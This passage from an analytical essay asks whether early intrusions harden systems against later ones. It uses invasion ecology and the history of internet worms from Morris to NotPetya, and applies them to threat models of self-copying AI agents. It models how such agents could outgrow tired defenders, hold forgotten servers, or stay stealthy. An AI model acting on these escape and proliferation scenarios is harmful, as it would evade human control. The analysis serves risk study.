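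Chen and van Kleunen count this as support for invasional meltdown, but the support depends on which comparison is used. A later alien did better after an earlier alien than after an earlier native, but worse than after no plant at all. Plants were also about 8 percent smaller in soil that had held both an invader and a community than in soil that had held only one of them. The relevant comparison for the hardening argument is between a world that had an early intruder and one that did not. On that comparison, the first invader in these pots hindered the second, perhaps partly because more plants had used the soil.

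The similarity between the two plants may explain some of the pattern. Chen and van Kleunen cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which soil where one plant had grown did less harm to the next when the two had less similar fungi in their roots. Two alien species had less similar fungi than an alien and a native did. If attackers follow the same pattern, whatever an early AI agent leaves behind will hinder its close imitators more than unfamiliar attackers.

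Native diversity reduced the advantage. Alien seedlings were 5.5 percent smaller when several native species had grown beside the first invader than when only one had. Chen and van Kleunen suggest that diverse communities build up a wider range of soil diseases, some of which also attack newcomers. In a later experiment, *Naturalized alien plants experience less negative soil-legacy effects* (2025), they again found that aliens suffered less from soil where plants had already grown. They also found that patchy soil gave aliens a competitive edge.

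Outdoors, the changes an invader leaves behind can complicate its removal. *Soil and litter legacy effects of pine invasion on subsequent reinvasion* (2025), on lodgepole pine in New Zealand, warns that land can remain open to invasion by the same species or others even after intensive control. Some of these changes may fade, but the loss of native plants may last longer. Thakur and colleagues found that invaders' effects on the physical and chemical properties of soil tended to weaken with time, while the loss of native plant diversity grew worse.

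### Arriving before or after a disturbance

An invader that kills many residents is itself a disturbance, so research on disturbances gives some idea of how long later invaders can get in more easily. In the bacterial experiment by Lear and colleagues, this period was short, but invaders already present before the disturbance also did fairly well. The first three introductions before the disturbance were more successful than the last three after it, whether the researchers added many invaders or few.

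A small, established population could gain more from an upheaval than a newcomer. The ants of Christmas Island and the gem clams of California both spent decades at low numbers before conditions changed in their favour. An AI agent with a few forgotten servers might benefit in the same way from a major outage or a better model.

*Disentangling the mechanisms underpinning disturbance-mediated invasion* separated two things a disturbance can provide, extra resources and vacant habitat. Extra resources gave fast-growing bacterial invaders an advantage over the residents, but vacant habitat made no difference, perhaps because the surviving residents could compete for it too. Defenders still at work after an incident might likewise reach the freed machines before new attackers do.

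### What carries over to computers

Ecology shows that an early invader can help or hinder a later one, often depending on a third species such as the crab. But we can't use it to estimate the odds for computer attacks, because the 253-fold figure comes from one snail species on one island, and software differs from a forest in some ways that make help more likely and others that make it less likely.

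Resources in nature regrow, as the pond's nutrient does once the first species dies out, but a patched vulnerability stays patched on that machine after the attacker has gone, unless someone reinstalls the old software. This favours hardening, because the protection doesn't depend on the early intruder staying.

Programmers, however, keep writing new code that contains new flaws, so early break-ins produce a lasting benefit only if they change how a company works. Suppose a company's software has 100 exploitable flaws. Each year its programmers remove 30 percent of them and introduce 30 new ones, so the total stays at 100. A wave of early break-ins then leads them to remove 40 extra flaws, leaving 60. If they go back to removing 30 percent a year, the total is 72 after one year and about 90 after four. If the break-ins persuade them to remove 50 percent every year from then on, the total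 stays at 60.

Attackers also adapt in ways that snails can't. If one route is closed, an intelligent attacker can wait for conditions to change, telephone an employee and ask for a password, buy access from another criminal, or pick up a leaked attack tool. In ecology, resistance to invasion depends on species' needs, which change slowly if at all, so experiments on bacteria and plants probably overstate how well a closed niche would keep out a determined person or a capable AI system.

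Human defenders have advantages over crabs. They can study the first intruder, guess what the second will want and protect it beforehand, and they can hire more staff when the existing team is worn out. Even on Christmas Island, the crabs returned to the invaded forest because people attacked the ants. The snails' spread after the ants shows that losing a defender can let in a second invader, but a company or government that notices the loss can prevent this.

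The mathematics of ecology may be more useful here than its particular results. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators for assessing the risk from AI from models of populations and ecosystems. It presents the indicators as illustrations of a method and discusses the method's limitations.

A simple population model shows why the loss of defenders could matter so much. Suppose each self-copying agent sets up an average of 0.20 new copies a day, while defenders shut down 25 percent of all agents a day. The population shrinks by 5 percent a day. If months of minor incidents tire the defenders until they manage only 15 percent, the population grows by 5 percent a day and doubles in about two weeks, even though the agents are no more capable than before. Using such a model would require measuring both rates, and a falling shutdown rate could give warning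 while there were still few agents.

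## Internet worms from 1988 to 2004 and the defences built after them

If early incidents harden anything, the effect should be visible in the history of computer worms, the internet's closest equivalent to the ecologists' experiments. Between 1988 and 2004, a series of worms broke into huge numbers of machines and mostly did less damage than they could have. Owners and software makers then changed their practices, and in two cases researchers measured how many machines remained vulnerable as the attacks went on.

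### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the internet. Each copy checked whether the machine already had one, but Morris had programmed it to stay one time in seven even if the answer was yes, in case an owner had faked the answer to keep it out. This happened so often that copies piled up until machines stopped working. The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Moore, Shannon and claffy recount in *Code-Red* (2002) that within seven hours a Harvard programmer was warning other users that a virus might be loose.

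Within weeks of the 1988 worm, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the first computer emergency response team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such incidents. When a worm called WANK spread in October 1989, the team issued an advisory about it. Someone would probably have founded such a team before long, but the 1988 worm clearly brought it forward. Many countries later set up their own.

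The Morris worm did less to improve software quality. It spread partly through a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program accepts more data than it has reserved memory for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can use to take control. Vendors fixed the program that Morris had exploited, but thirteen years later Code Red used a buffer overflow in a different program, as did most of the large worms that followed it.

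### Slapper and the 891 web servers

*Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) provides the best direct measurement of how computer owners respond to an attack. On 30 July 2002 the maintainers of OpenSSL, free software that many web servers used to encrypt connections, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over the server. They released a fix the same morning. Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, had heard about the flaw in advance and was ready to watch what server owners did.

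To find servers, he fed 10,000 random dictionary words into a search engine and collected the encrypted websites that came up. He kept those that advertised OpenSSL and dropped the machines of two administrators who complained, which left 891. Twice a day he sent each server a message that was one byte too long. A repaired server rejected the message, while a vulnerable one accepted it without harm. This tested for the flaw directly, so he did not have to rely on the version number a server displayed.

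Owners had fixed 16 percent of the servers within a day and just under a third after two weeks. A week later, they had almost stopped fixing more. On day 27, 60 percent of the servers were still vulnerable.

These owners should have been better than average, because they had chosen to run security software and most of them used Unix systems, whose administrators had a reputation for being experienced. Every major supplier had an update ready within two days. Owners could also have closed the hole by changing one line in a settings file to turn off an obsolete form of encryption, but no more than ten of the servers showed signs of that change at any one time.

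On 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, a worm called Slapper began to break in through the flaw. Almost 60 percent of the servers, about 530, were still vulnerable. Owners began a second wave of patching at once, and about three weeks later the vulnerable share was levelling off towards about a third. The owners of about 240 of the 530 servers acted because of the worm.

News of the Slapper worm travelled through the same channels as news of the flaw, so Rescorla doubted that most of those who patched late had missed the original warning. He thought it more likely that they had a policy, stated or not, of acting only when somebody was exploiting a flaw. One large hosting company fixed none of its servers before Slapper and all of them afterwards. Such a policy has some merit, since patches can break things. The first OpenSSL fix contained a mistake that let outsiders crash the server,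 and the maintainers had to replace it ten days later.

Rescorla divided owners into three roughly equal groups: those who act on a warning, those who act on an attack, and those who do nothing. Early exploitation can prompt only the second group to act. The third group included universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers, not just abandoned websites.

Owners had stopped making repairs on their own before the worm appeared, so this is unusually good evidence that the attack caused the later repairs. In a 2004 exchange on a network operators' mailing list, Rescorla pointed out that an exploit would have been about as useful to an attacker on day 45 as on day 25.

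In the same exchange, Sean Donelan (2004) said he had seen this pattern often and called it the 40/40 rule. About 40 percent of vulnerable machines are patched before an exploit appears and about 40 percent afterwards, whether the owners have had two weeks' notice or six months. He offered it as a rule of thumb and gave no data, and Rescorla's own study covers a single flaw. But if the rule is even roughly right, extra time between a warning and a serious attack does little to get more machines patched unless a lesser attack happens in between.

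Slapper nearly halved the number of these servers that a later attacker could take over. Attackers could still use the third that were still vulnerable against other sites. Slapper joined the machines it infected into a botnet that could flood other sites with traffic, and patching a website does not protect it from such a flood.

### Code Red and its flawed first version

A year before Slapper, an incompetent attack and, soon after it, a competent one exploited the same flaw, which is the sequence the hardening argument describes. On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm that exploited the flaw appeared on 12 July. Its author made a mistake with the random numbers that picked its targets, so every copy worked through the same list of addresses. New copies mostly attacked machines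 that the worm had already infected or could not infect, and it did little damage.

Researchers at eEye analysed the worm overnight and named it Code Red. Defenders now had a patch, a full analysis and a harmless demonstration of the attack. On 19 July a version with the mistake corrected began to spread, and it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute. The week between the two versions was evidently too short for the first to protect many people, though nobody knows how many more machines the second would have infected without it.

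The corrected worm stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed, and was due to start again on 1 August. Moore and colleagues used the pause to measure the effect of a large and well-publicised attack. Every day from 24 July, they tested 10,000 machines drawn at random from those the worm had infected. Until the end of the month, the patched share rose by an average of only 1.5 percent a day, despite national news coverage that gave the date of the worm's return. After the worm came back, the share climbed from 32 percent to 64 percent.

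The machines in this sample had already been infected once, and two-thirds were still unpatched when the second infection started. Many of the owners probably never knew about the first. Infections rose each morning and fell each evening, which suggests that many of the machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, made a more optimistic estimate for the same period using a less direct method. In July each infected machine infected about 1.8 others an hour at the start of the outbreak, and in August only about 0.7. They inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the 11 days between. But the worm would also have spread more slowly if owners had switched machines off or internet providers had filtered its traffic, as some did,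 so Moore and colleagues' tests are a more reliable guide to patching.

The response also varied widely by country. By 14 August, owners had patched 66 percent of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. Moore and colleagues blamed poor communication with countries where English is not the main language. An early incident may therefore harden one part of the world and leave another almost unchanged, and worms spread regardless of borders.

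Other attackers struck before patching was finished. Code Red II, which was unrelated to Code Red despite its name, began exploiting the same flaw on 4 August. It left a backdoor on each machine that gave anyone full control. Nimda appeared six weeks later, on 18 September, and spread in at least five ways, including by email and through infected web pages. Another was to search for the backdoors Code Red II had left, as Staniford and colleagues describe. If an owner installed Microsoft's patch after the August infection but never removed the backdoor, Nimda could still use it to infect the machine, even though the patch kept Code Red out.

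### Slammer, Blaster and Sasser

Several more large worms appeared over the next three years. Slammer hit Microsoft's database software in January 2003. Blaster spread that August through a flaw in a basic Windows communication service. Errata Security (2013) describes it as the first worm to threaten every Windows desktop in its default state. Sasser followed in the spring of 2004.

| Worm | Patch available | Worm appeared | Days between |
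|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, corrected version | 26 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 23 |
| Slapper | 30 July 2002 | 13 September 2002 | 45 |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 |

Each of the five worms exploited a vulnerability that the vendor had already patched, on machines where nobody had installed the patch. Each new outbreak shows that the earlier ones had done little to make patching a habit. People who patched against Slapper in September 2002 had learned only to fix the vulnerability it used.

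Estimates of Blaster's size differ by a factor of a hundred. Errata Security dismisses figures of around 100,000 machines as nonsense, puts the total at well over 10 million, and notes that the US Department of Defense alone had more than 100,000 infections. The security company Symantec counted more than 572,000, according to Internet News' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*. The low counts generally come from monitoring attack traffic at particular points on the internet, which misses machines behind company firewalls. This uncertainty makes worms hard to compare, so a smaller count for a later worm is weak evidence of better defences.

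Blaster's author also used shared tools, copying the attack code from an exploit that someone had published on a mailing list two weeks earlier.

### Welchia, the worm that installed the patch

A week after Blaster, someone released a worm to harden computers directly. Welchia, also called Nachi, entered Windows computers through the same vulnerability as Blaster. It deleted Blaster's program file, downloaded the missing patch from Microsoft's website, installed it and restarted the machine. Welchia was a crude version of Christiano's aligned AI that takes over vulnerable computers before a hostile one can, but it was also meant to fix the vulnerability it had used.

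Each copy of the Welchia worm sent out a stream of small test messages to find machines to repair, and thousands of copies doing so at once overloaded company networks. Staff at some firms lost access to critical systems. According to Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Symantec raised its threat rating for Welchia from level 2 to level 4, and a Symantec manager complained that the worm was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Installing the patch did not protect a network from this traffic, because it came from other machines.

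According to slides from NANOG, a group for North American network operators, Welchia concentrated on addresses close to the machine it was on, so some networks had severe trouble while others had little. Where its repair worked, it presumably protected the machine from every later attacker who needed that flaw, which ordinary intrusions do not do. Nobody seems to know how many machines it repaired. That benefit has to be weighed against the networks that went down and the hours that administrators lost during an emergency.

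### Microsoft's overhaul and what came before it

The larger claim for the worms is that they changed how the world's biggest software company wrote its products.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent every employee a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted it in full. Gates wrote that when the company had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, it should choose security. He mentioned the highly publicised viruses of the previous year and the terrorist attacks of 11 September. A decade later, Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* named Code Red, Nimda and the "I Love You" email virus as the attacks that led to the memo.

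Microsoft stopped work on its next server system and two Windows updates for 10 to 12 weeks in early 2002 while programmers searched the code for flaws, as Thurrott (2002) reported in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*. The company later made this a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, which Lipner and Howard (2005) describe in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Designers first list the ways someone could attack a product. Programmers run tools that scan the code for common mistakes and others that feed it malformed data. Before release, a separate security team reviews the result. Features that few customers need are off by default, so that a flaw in them endangers fewer people.

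Some of this was under way before the worms. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard recalls that in 2001 he joined a small group that helped product teams write safer code. The group could not keep up with demand, so he and a colleague started writing a book. They were evidently still working on it when Code Red and Nimda struck, since he says lessons from the worms improved it. In October 2001, programmers working on .NET found worrying flaws in their own code and stopped development to look for more. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the January memo as the start of Microsoft's third security initiative in a year.

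Thurrott instead traced the initiative to an executive's reaction to an embarrassment in late 2001, probably the discovery of a serious flaw in the networking features of Windows XP only weeks after it went on sale. Outside researchers had found the flaw, and no worm was involved.

The worms seem to have sped up and expanded a change that a few people inside Microsoft already wanted. Howard remembers that the two worms led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server, a stronger argument to executives than a list of bugs. He also says the worms prompted the team behind Microsoft's compiler, the tool that turns programmers' code into a working program, to think about adding defences automatically. Academic researchers had already published a similar defence in 1998.

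The firewall in Windows XP is easier to attribute to a worm. A firewall blocks unrequested connections from outside, which is how Blaster arrived. Windows XP had included one since 2001, but it was off by default and few people knew it existed. Service Pack 2, a large free update in August 2004, improved the firewall and turned it on by default. Blaster had shown why the default should change, and the change didn't depend on any new technology. In *Sasser* (Naraine, 2005), a director of Microsoft's security response centre lists it among the important developments after Blaster.

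### Whether the overhaul worked

Microsoft's preferred evidence was a count of its own security bulletins. By its count, it issued 40 bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server in the first 320 days after release, and 9 in the same period for Windows Server 2003, the first server system to go through the code search. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives counts over a different period of 62 for Windows 2000 Server and 24 for Windows Server 2003.

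Critics objected that Microsoft had changed its rating scale between the two products. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that staff had re-rated the older bulletins on the newer scale. That answers the objection, but Microsoft was still rating its own products. Bulletins also count only the flaws that people have found and reported, so they give little evidence of how many remain or whether the supply can ever run out.

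Blaster was a better test because it was a real attack. Windows Server 2003 contained the flaw that Blaster used, so the 2002 search had missed it. But Microsoft had built the system with one of the new compiler defences, which places a check value in memory next to the space an overflow would spill out of. If an overflow changes that value, the program shuts down. Blaster could crash the service on Windows Server 2003 but not take over the machine. This kind of defence is more useful than a patch because it can work against flaws nobody has found yet.

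Service Pack 2 seems to have worked even better. In late 2005 Microsoft's free clean-up tool was still removing 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day (Naraine, 2005, *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*). Of these, 79 percent were on the original Windows XP, 21 percent were on machines with Service Pack 1, and almost none were on machines with Service Pack 2. The figures for Sasser were similar. The firewall and the patch for Blaster's flaw both came in Service Pack 2, so these numbers don't show how much each one helped. People who install large updates are also likely to be careful in other ways, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, because Service Pack 2 closed the route that Blaster used.

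Practice in responding to worms also helped. Microsoft told Naraine that recovery took 38 days for Blaster and 5 days for Sasser. Blaster was the larger outbreak, which may explain part of the difference. But Microsoft had also rewritten its emergency procedures after Blaster, and it published instructions for dealing with Sasser within three hours of the first reports.

By May 2005 a year had passed without another big network worm, and Microsoft gave some of the credit to the firewall and to the 200 million customers who now received patches automatically. Marc Maiffret, one of the eEye researchers who had analysed Code Red, was not persuaded, saying that five major worms in five years made a quiet year about average. He also thought that capable criminals had a good reason to avoid worms, because an outbreak makes everybody patch holes that an unnoticed intruder could have kept using.

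If Maiffret was right, the worms had partly changed the kind of attack without reducing what attackers could achieve. Other analysts whom Naraine interviewed made a similar point, noting that spyware, malicious email and identity theft continued. This is a problem for the hardening argument, because the later attackers it concerns have good reason to avoid notice. The middle third of Rescorla's server owners act when they learn of an attack, so a stealthy attack would not prompt them to act.

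The next notable worm, Zotob, arrived in August 2005, less than five days after Microsoft published a bulletin on the flaw it used. It mainly infected computers running Windows 2000, which predated the overhaul. In *The Zotob Worm*, Schneier wrote that it was not a big deal and was famous because it had infected CNN. It caused serious trouble on some of the more than 500 networks his company was monitoring and went unnoticed on others. A 21-year-old had paid an 18-year-old to write it, apparently for profit, and within days rival versions were taking over machines that others had infected.

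New defences also spread only as fast as people replaced or updated their computers. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (April 2003) predicted that servers designed after the overhaul would take several years to make up even half of those in use, and that desktop computers would take longer. The defences also had to cover a growing amount of software. James Forshaw, a security researcher who has studied Windows since the overhaul began, wrote for Microsoft in 2022 that exploitable flaws had definitely become harder to find, but that there were more places to look for them.

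### Conficker, four years after the firewall

In November 2008, a worm called Conficker began to spread by exploiting another flaw in Windows, which Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. The flaw was present in every version of Windows then in use, including Vista and Windows Server 2008, which Microsoft had developed after the memo. A firewall could block the worm, but many people had set theirs to allow file and printer sharing, which also let Conficker in.

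*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still had no patch by January 2009. Rescorla had projected that about the same share of the web servers he studied would stay unpatched after Slapper. The two groups of machines are too different to compare closely, but the similar shares give no sign that six years of worms had changed the behaviour of people who never patch. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya again infected many unpatched machines.

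Conficker's makers also adapted, releasing a version at the end of December that could spread on USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer kept it out. The worm turned off Windows updates and common antivirus programs on the machines it infected.

The defenders, however, were far better organised than in 2001. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 newly generated web addresses for instructions, and the attackers needed to own only one of them. In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run internet addresses formed a working group that took over or blocked each day's addresses. The attackers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, but after two slips in March, the group largely prevented them from controlling the botnet. The attackers did have time to sell fake antivirus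 software to nearly a million people. There had been no comparable cooperation against Code Red, and the group probably relied a good deal on what its members had learned from earlier worms.

Cleaning the infected machines was slow. The addresses now led to servers under the defenders' control, which logged a connection from every infected machine. Asghari and colleagues used these records to follow the infection in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. It peaked around the end of 2010 and then declined by a median of 37 percent a year, so the number of infected machines halved about every year and a half. Six years after the outbreak, nearly a million machines were still infected.

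Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to tell people about infections and help remove them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with such centres cleaned up Conficker faster than other countries. The German and Dutch centres had passed data about infected customers to internet providers, but the providers may have ignored it because the attackers had lost control of the botnet and each clean-up cost money.

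That saving was probably a false one, because although Conficker had become harmless, the machines it had infected were still easy for new attackers to enter. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's victims with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15 percent of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in Conficker's records. That figure may be too high because internet providers reassign addresses, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent. Both botnets had infected only a small share of internet users, so chance would have produced a much smaller overlap.

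## WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017

The closest historical match to the hardening argument is a pair of attacks in 2017, neither of which involved AI. In May, a badly made worm called WannaCry spread around the world. NotPetya, a deliberately destructive worm that used the same leaked exploit, followed 46 days later. Defenders therefore had much more warning than the week between the flawed and working versions of Code Red. The gap was also about twice as long as the wave of patching after Slapper had lasted.

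### A patch, a leak and two attacks

The exploit, known as EternalBlue, targeted the part of Windows that shares files between machines. Most researchers believe that the US National Security Agency developed it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch, according to the annual security report of Cisco (2018), a network equipment maker.

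| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the exploit | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on how AI will affect organisations with weak security, argues that the real problem with EternalBlue was how long users took to install the patch, and that calling it a zero-day hides this.

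The leak helped later attackers more than WannaCry did, because it gave anyone a working exploit that only a very skilled team could have written. NotPetya's developers could take the exploit directly from the leak and needed nothing from WannaCry, so the two attacks are a fairly clean test of whether a weak attack protects people from a strong one.

### How WannaCry went wrong

WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Ransomware usually needed somebody to open an attachment or click a link, but WannaCry could infect an unpatched Windows machine without any action by its user. According to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

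WannaCry's most obvious flaw was a built-in stop condition. Each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. On the first day, a security researcher made the address live, and most of the spread stopped. Křoustek (2017) reported in *WannaCry update* that attempted infections among users of Avast, an antivirus company, soon fell from about 10,000 an hour to about 2,000. Nobody outside the group behind WannaCry knows why it included the check. Křoustek guessed that the group wanted an emergency brake.

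WannaCry's payment system was also poor, because it kept no record of which victims had paid and the attackers had no reliable way to know whose files to unlock. Cisco estimated that they received about 312 payments, worth $93,531 at the time and about $143,000 when they cashed out. By comparison, Angler, a toolkit that criminals used to infect web browsers, had been earning about $100 million a year. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives a higher estimate of WannaCry's earnings, about $250,000, and puts the economic losses at more than $4 billion.

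WannaCry's payment system counts as a flaw only if the attackers wanted money. Investigators blamed North Korea, but the motive is still unclear, and Cisco reported that the US government and many researchers thought the ransom demand was a cover for destroying data. The stop condition is better evidence of incompetence, because it limited the damage whatever the attackers were trying to do.

Other people soon changed or removed the kill switch. Within four days Avast had found at least six variants that checked different addresses, and several samples with no check. *Ransomware* (2022) cites an estimate of more than 12,000 modified variants by 2019. In August 2018 one of the variants infected more than 10,000 computers at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. WannaCry may not have contributed anything to NotPetya, but less skilled attackers could reuse it as a working worm after correcting one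 simple mistake.

### The National Health Service

WannaCry did some of its best-documented damage in England's National Health Service (NHS), which was not a specific target. It locked staff out of computers at 34 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts were disrupted without reporting an infection, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution.

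NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that there were about 19,000 in total. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's central computer systems, had told trusts to install the patch, but nobody had a formal way to check whether they had done so. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. Only about 5 percent of NHS equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported.

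Two of the infected trusts had already suffered other attacks. Barts Health, one of the largest in England, had been hit in January 2017. Northern Lincolnshire and Goole had cancelled 2,800 appointments after a ransomware attack in October 2016, but evidently had still not patched or isolated all its vulnerable machines when WannaCry struck seven months later. Two trusts are too few to show whether earlier attacks generally help victims resist later ones.

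The health service was also lucky. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions, and NHS England thought this was because the worm had reached those regions before the researcher stopped it. In the following four months, NHS staff found 92 more organisations with machines trying to contact the stop address. Some were probably investigating the worm, but others may have caught it after it had become harmless.

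### How many machines owners patched in six weeks

The best record of patching before and after WannaCry comes from Qualys (2018), a company that scans its customers' networks for known flaws. The number of vulnerable machines Qualys detected fell gradually for a month after Microsoft released the patch. The number nearly doubled after the exploit leaked, largely because Qualys had used part of the leaked code to build a better test. Knowing that a working exploit was public did not lead most customers to act. Widespread patching began only in mid-May, after WannaCry was in the news, and by late May few of the machines Qualys could see were still vulnerable.

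This is good evidence that WannaCry caused the patching, because the patch had been available for two months and the exploit for one. But companies that pay for such scans are probably more careful than most, and the scans missed machines the companies did not know they had.

Other measurements found many more vulnerable machines. In the days around the WannaCry outbreak, about 15 percent of Avast users who ran its network scanner had not installed the patch. *Petya-based ransomware using EternalBlue to infect computers around the world* (Křoustek, 2017) reports that the scanner found 38 million unpatched PCs in the week before NotPetya. Křoustek did not give the total number scanned, so we can't tell from the two figures how much patching happened in between.

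A month after WannaCry, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found 91,081 vulnerable machines that anyone online could reach. That was about 4 percent of the 2.3 million devices offering the same kind of file sharing, though many of those did not run Windows. Help Net Security's *EternalBlue vulnerability scanner statistics reveal there are exposed hosts worldwide* reports that in early July, users of a free scanner found about 60,000 vulnerable machines, 11 percent of the 537,000 that responded. These users had chosen to look for the flaw, so they may not be typical either.

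WannaCry was conspicuous enough that owners also cleaned up after quieter intruders, who had prompted little patching. The Shadow Brokers had leaked a backdoor, DoublePulsar, along with the exploit, and these intruders had installed it on about 100,000 machines reachable from the internet. The number fell slowly until WannaCry appeared, then dropped sharply and was 16,206 a month later, according to Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*. Some owners may only have taken machines offline for a while, since the total number of exposed file-sharing services also fell at first and then started to rise again.

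The figures suggest that six weeks was long enough for most well-run companies to install one patch. A lot more time might not have helped much with the rest. One large French organisation in the July scans had patched almost everything but still had two vulnerable machines among about 10,000. Mitja Kolsek, a security researcher, commented on such cases and thought the machines were probably ones that staff could not update for some reason but kept on the network because the business needed them.

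### Why patched machines still fell to NotPetya

NotPetya entered companies through an update to M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program that more than 80 percent of Ukrainian companies used. The attackers had broken into the program's update system, so customers who installed the update also installed NotPetya. Křoustek called this a bitter paradox, because security experts always advise people to update their software. That advice had become more urgent after WannaCry six weeks earlier.

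Once inside a network, NotPetya could spread in two ways. It could use EternalBlue and a related exploit from the same leak, both of which Microsoft's March patch blocked. It could also steal the passwords and other credentials of people logged in to an infected machine and use them to enter other machines. Stolen administrator credentials worked even on patched machines, which had to accept such credentials so that staff could manage them remotely.

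A few unpatched computers could endanger the rest of a network. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, each with a 5 percent chance of having an administrator logged in. If 300 are unpatched, at least one of them almost certainly exposes an administrator's account. Patching 97 percent of the computers leaves 30 unpatched, and the chance is still 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent, so this removes only about a fifth of the risk. With three unpatched, the chance is about 14 percent. Even patching every computer would not remove the danger completely, because an administrator might be logged in to the computer that received the bad update.

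NotPetya spread throughout at least one company that had patched 97 percent of its computers, according to Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018).

NotPetya showed a ransom demand, but its victims could not recover their files by paying. Three days after the attack, Křoustek (2017), in *Things we have learned about Petna, the Petya-based malware*, thought sloppy work might explain this. By February 2018 Microsoft had concluded that the attack was clearly intended to destroy data, because it had no way to give each victim a working key. That month the American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

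The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is more than $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. This figure and the $4 billion for WannaCry are rough, because many victims never published their losses. By these estimates, NotPetya did more than twice as much damage as WannaCry, probably on fewer machines.

### Whether WannaCry reduced the damage

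The main evidence that WannaCry helped comes from Microsoft's investigation of networks that NotPetya had attacked. Microsoft found that NotPetya had spread more through stolen credentials than through the exploit, and thought this was likely because of the emergency patching that followed WannaCry. If companies had patched at the pace Qualys recorded in April, the exploit would have worked on many more machines.

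WannaCry had also put some defenders on alert. Early on 27 June, Microsoft's head of information security, Bret Arsenault, learned that NotPetya had infected a supplier's device in Ukraine. His team cut all of Ukraine off from Microsoft's network almost at once, although it was the last week of the company's financial year. According to ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*, Arsenault mentioned that NotPetya came right after WannaCry. But a company with Microsoft's expertise might have reacted as quickly without that earlier attack.

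Infection counts appear to support the same view. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives an early Microsoft figure of fewer than 20,000 infected machines, over 70 percent of them in Ukraine. Avast saw about 20,000 NotPetya attacks on its users, compared with the 1.5 million WannaCry attacks it had blocked by then.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Microsoft's early worldwide total must be much too low, since the chairman of the shipping company Maersk said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. NotPetya may not have infected all of them, but Maersk alone probably lost more machines than Microsoft counted.

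WannaCry scanned the internet for computers to infect, while NotPetya mostly scanned the networks it was already in. A company with no link to an infected network was therefore fairly safe from NotPetya, whether or not it had patched. So NotPetya would have infected fewer companies than WannaCry even if nobody had installed patches in May.

Patching could have helped most at companies that had unpatched machines but guarded their administrators' accounts well. Where those accounts were easy to steal, NotPetya could spread without the exploit, so the patch may have changed only how it moved between machines. WannaCry probably reduced NotPetya's damage somewhat, but there is no good estimate of how much. The earlier attack did not stop an attacker that had a trusted way in and more than one way to spread.

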